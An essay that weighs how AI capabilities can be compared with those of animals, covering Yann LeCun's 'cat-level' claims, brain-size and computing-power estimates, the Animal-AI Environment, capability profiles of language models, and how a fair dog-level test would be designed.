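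In reports of his two latest statements, Yann LeCun compares AI with people, not animals. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that language is easy for machines and the real world is hard. He pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training, or a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, while any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice.

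In the other statement, reported on 30 November by 杨 (2026) in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, LeCun compares the data used to train a large language model with the data a child receives through sight. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words, at about three bytes each. LeCun rounds this to 100 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 115 terabytes through sight alone. He concludes that training on text will never be enough for human-level AI.

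The similarity between the two amounts doesn't show that the visual data make the difference. Children blind from birth receive none of these data and still learn to talk, reason and find their way around. Large amounts of video aren't enough either. The abstract quoted in *AMI not AGI?* describes V-JEPA 2, a world model from June 2025 that trained on more than a million hours of internet video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the model is far less capable than a four-year-old.

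### Which parts of the claim hold in late 2026

V-JEPA 2 made progress on what LeCun had complained about. After training on fewer than 62 additional hours of robot video, it could control robot arms in two laboratories from which it had no data. Given a picture of the desired result, it planned how to pick up objects and put them in place, without any training for that task. But this is only a small part of what a cat can do.

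Other robots have equally uneven abilities. According to Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks*, a coffee-making robot could probably pour drinks faster than a barista, but would struggle to find an old, lukewarm cup in a room and reheat it in the microwave. Robots do well at many things people find hard and badly at many things people find easy, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox after Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, who described it in a 1988 book.

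LeCun's claim about the physical world therefore still looks right, but his claim about reasoning doesn't. In February 2024 he said that a cat could reason "much better than the biggest LLMs" (large language models). GPT-6 Astra has since beaten the ARC-AGI-3 games, which require both reasoning and planning, so it is no longer plausible that AI can't plan at all. LeCun now says that language models are very good at programming and maths.

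His best-known examples also don't support the comparison with cats. No cat can load a dishwasher or drive a car, so a machine that fails at these tasks is worse than a person but not necessarily worse than a cat. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that in July 2026 he cited the abilities of a ten-year-old as well as those of a house cat. Only the cat's abilities are relevant to "cat-level". Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, gives better examples, such as getting around on window ledges and pouncing on prey.

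The order LeCun predicted hasn't held up well. AI has overtaken most people in several intellectual fields, but no one has yet built a machine that handles its surroundings as well as a cat does. He could reply that a system without that ability isn't human-level. But that would make his prediction nearly true by definition, because "human-level" would then include the animal's abilities.

It also isn't clear that a better world model would give AI everything it lacks. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model has to contain or whether it would lead to general intelligence. The article also describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys.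 The model could give reasonable routes, but did very badly when they asked for a detour. Researchers have tested animals on detours for decades, so they can test AI for this weakness without agreeing on what a world model is.

### Comparing hardware with brains

Another way to rank a machine among animals is to compare its size or speed with a brain's. LeCun compared sizes in a February 2024 interview quoted in *LLM vs. a cat?*. He estimated that a cat's brain has 800 million neurons, each with about 2,000 synapses, or connections, for a total of 1.6 trillion. He equated a synapse with a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network. GPT-4 reportedly had eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total, so by this measure it was slightly bigger than a cat's brain. But LeCun thought it was less intelligent than a cat, and concluded that its design lacked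 something important.

This conclusion depends on a synapse being equivalent to about one parameter. The linguist Mark Liberman objected that a synapse, together with the cells it connects, is much more complicated than a parameter. If one synapse were equivalent to 100 parameters, GPT-4 would be only about a ninetieth of the size of a cat's brain, and size alone might explain why it was less capable. One commenter pointed out that the comparison errs in the other direction, because much of a cat's brain keeps its heart beating and coordinates its legs, which a language model doesn't have to do.

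Older comparisons use computing speed. In the 1990s Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to do the work of a human retina. The whole brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's circuitry, so he multiplied and rounded up to 10^14 operations a second. Smaller brains get lower figures, so the method ranks animals by brain size. The inventor Ray Kurzweil marked similar levels for the brains of an insect, a mouse and a human on a graph of how much computing power $1,000 would buy each year. His figure for the human brain was about 10^16, a hundred times Moravec's.

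Supporters of such estimates mostly use them to forecast when computers will be powerful enough to match a brain, given the right software. Even a large error may not change the forecast much, because computing power has grown exponentially. If it doubles every 18 months, an estimate that is too low by a factor of 100 makes the forecast only about ten years too early. The estimates can also help explain why a machine fails. If a computer is far more powerful than a mouse's brain by any reasonable estimate but can't do what a mouse does, the problem probably lies in its software, training or body.

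But equal hardware doesn't show equal ability. A neural network has as many parameters before training as afterwards, but it can't do anything useful until it's trained. Brain size can mislead too. Ravens have much smaller brains than chimpanzees, but matched them on the cylinder test.

### Putting a machine in the animal's place

The Animal-AI Environment is a computer game that works as a virtual animal laboratory. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced it, and a 2023 paper of the same name by Voudouris, Slater and colleagues describes a later version. The player is a small ball in a square arena 40 times its width. The ball can look like a hedgehog, a panda or a pig to keep children interested. Green and yellow balls stand for food and add points, red ones subtract points, and the score falls steadily over time. Experimenters build tasks out of walls, ramps, tunnels and transparent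 barriers.

In one task the player has to stay still while a green ball drops behind a wall, and then go and find it. This tests object permanence, as one of the cleaner wrasse's tasks did. Psychologists have done the same experiment, with cups and real rewards, on human infants, several species of primate and four species of parrot.

The game's main collection has 900 tasks, arranged in ten levels. The easiest involve little more than moving towards food, while the hardest require using objects as tools. More than 60 entrants competed in a 2019 contest to build programs that could solve these tasks without having seen them. In a later comparison, 59 children aged six to ten played 40 of the tasks, four from each level. The children and the programs did about equally well at basic navigation and both did badly at using tools, but the children did much better at detours and at finding hidden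 food.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that could also process images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At each turn, a model received a picture of the scene and replied with short commands to move a given distance, turn by a given angle, or think aloud. It could also look back at everything it had seen and done in that task. Each model attempted every task three times. The models managed some tasks without special training, but the children did better. These models are two years old, so we can't infer from this result how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

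It also could not show that a model was above or below a dog. The tasks imitate animal experiments, but those experiments used real barriers and real food. To compare them, someone would have to get dogs to play the game or build the tasks for a robot. The game's designers hoped instead to separate abilities that occur together in animals but may not in AI. A dog that can walk around a fence can probably also remember for a moment where its ball went, but a program might have been trained to do only one of these.

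### Object permanence in a capability profile

More recent models also seem weak at object permanence, at least in written tests. In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues published capability profiles of six models from Google and OpenAI in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They took 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks and had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each ability every question required. They then combined abilities that questions tended to require together, leaving eight abilities.

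| Ability | Correct answers on questions that need it (%) | Average capability |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 59.0 | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2 | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8 | 4.02 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 58.8 | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | 56.0 | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 57.3 | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8 | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 45.8 | 0.29 |

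The method compares a model's capability with what the question demands:

margin = capability − demand

Most questions need several abilities, and a strong one can't fully make up for a weak one. Prunty and colleagues therefore combine the margins with a formula that gives the lowest more influence:

combined margin = −ln(average of e^(−margin))

If a model has a margin of 3 on one ability and −1 on another, the ordinary average is 1 but the combined margin is −0.33. The method then uses the combined margins to find the capabilities that best explain which questions each model got right.

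Object permanence came last on both measures in the table, but it is less clear that models are worse at it than at the other abilities. Prunty and colleagues define the demand levels separately for each ability, and don't assume that a level 2 demand on object permanence is as hard as a level 2 demand on memory. If the raters had put every question that needs object permanence one level higher, the formula would give nearly the same predictions with a capability of 1.29 instead of 0.29, and instrumental reasoning would be last. The two weakest abilities were also difficult to separate from the others in the analysis, because hard questions tend to require many abilities at once.

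Comparing different models on the same ability is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, while the next best model scored 2.37, yet object permanence remained among its weakest abilities. This supports part of LeCun's argument, since a model can get much better at planning without a similar improvement in reasoning about objects. It also counts against expecting both abilities to appear together at "cat-level". None of the six models was newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several were small, cheap versions, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

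A low score for object permanence wouldn't put a model below fish, because the cleaner wrasse that Aellen and colleagues tested did no better than chance at it.

### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

Psychologists distinguish competence, what an individual can do, from performance, what it does in a particular test. Macphail had this in mind when he warned that an animal might fail because it wasn't hungry or couldn't see the pictures. Machines have equivalent problems. In the experiment by Mecattaf and colleagues, a model saw nothing between giving a command and completing it. If it moved 20 units, momentum carried it slightly too far. It could have moved in short steps and looked after each one, so this doesn't excuse every failure. Still, a child can watch the screen the whole time, whereas a model might have known where the food was and missed it because it couldn't see while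 moving.

A machine can also pass a test without having the ability being tested. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been watching for tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number. Psychologists have since tried to design experiments in which simpler strategies like this would fail.

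*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) tests a method of inferring abilities, such as object permanence, from test results. The researchers tried it on 30 artificial agents they built for the Animal-AI Environment. "Fraudster" agents lacked object permanence but behaved in sophisticated ways that could look like it. "Achilles heel" agents had object permanence but were poor at something else that could make them fail. A good method has to distinguish the two types even if they get the same number of tasks right.

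For example, a program might go to the place where it last saw something move. It would find a ball that dropped behind a wall, but not if the ball then rolled through a hidden tunnel to a second wall. An agent that keeps track of the ball could work out that it is behind the second wall. Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues recommend using animal experiments this way, to check whether an agent can apply a common-sense idea in settings it didn't train on.

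Strict controls can lead to a different mistake if researchers apply them only to animals and machines. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls it "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of how well people do. People sometimes walk into glass doors, so a critic who says that a robot doesn't understand transparent barriers because it sometimes bumps into one is holding it to a standard that people don't meet. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games could mislead in the same way, since most human attempts at the public games failed. Researchers should still count the robot's mistakes, but they need to give real people or dogs the same test and judge their mistakes by the same standard.

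### What a dog-level test would need

A usable test of whether a machine is dog-level would start with a specific list of tasks and scores from many dogs on each. The seven tasks that Bognár and colleagues gave to 129 pet dogs would be a reasonable beginning. The machine would then do the same tasks, with a body and senses that gave it no large advantage or handicap. Dogs might find a hidden treat by smell, for instance, so the experimenters would have to mask the smell or test the machine on something else. They should also report how much practice the machine had, and keep some versions of the tasks secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

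They would also need to decide in advance how to treat mixed results. Requiring the machine to do at least as well as the median dog on every task would be too strict, because most dogs would fail. If performance on five tasks were unrelated, only one dog in 32 would reach the median on all of them. Dogs' abilities are somewhat correlated, so more would pass, but still fewer than half. A more sensible rule would set the pass mark for each task at a level that 90 per cent of dogs reach. At least 59 per cent of dogs would then pass all five. Under this rule, a machine that failed one task wouldn't count as dog-level, however well it did on the other four, and researchers could report which task it failed.

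"Fish-level" would need all this and a choice of species. Even then, many results for fish aren't comparable with results for dogs. The wrasse's detour task and the dogs' cylinder test both use a transparent barrier, but the first is scored by the number of bumps and the second by the percentage of correct trials. Nobody can convert one score into the other, so researchers would have to design a version that works both in air and under water.

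The cylinder test shows how much work a single task involves. A dog first practises with an opaque tube, then has to take food from the end of a transparent one without lunging at the food. Dogs succeeded 79.1 per cent of the time. Engineers might want to give the same test to a four-legged robot that picks things up with its mouth.

A robot that went to the end of every tube would score 100 per cent, but it would have shown no self-control, because it had no tendency to lunge at the food. The engineers could first train it to go straight to any food it sees, before introducing the opaque tube. They should change the tube's position, length and angle between trials, so that the robot can't succeed by repeating one memorised movement. They also need to decide how much experience of transparent objects to allow the robot, since many pet dogs will have encountered glass doors.

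Kabadayi and colleagues gave each bird ten trials, which is too few to place one robot reliably. With a pass mark of eight out of ten, a robot that succeeded as often as dogs do would fail about 35 per cent of the time, and one that succeeded half the time would pass about 5 per cent of the time. Over 100 trials, chance would typically move the score by only about 4 percentage points. A dog could learn during so many trials, but engineers could reset the robot's memory before each one.

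If the robot then scored 79 per cent, "dog-level on the cylinder test" would be a fair description. "Wolf-level" or "macaque-level" would be just as fair, because grey wolves and rhesus macaques scored almost the same as dogs.
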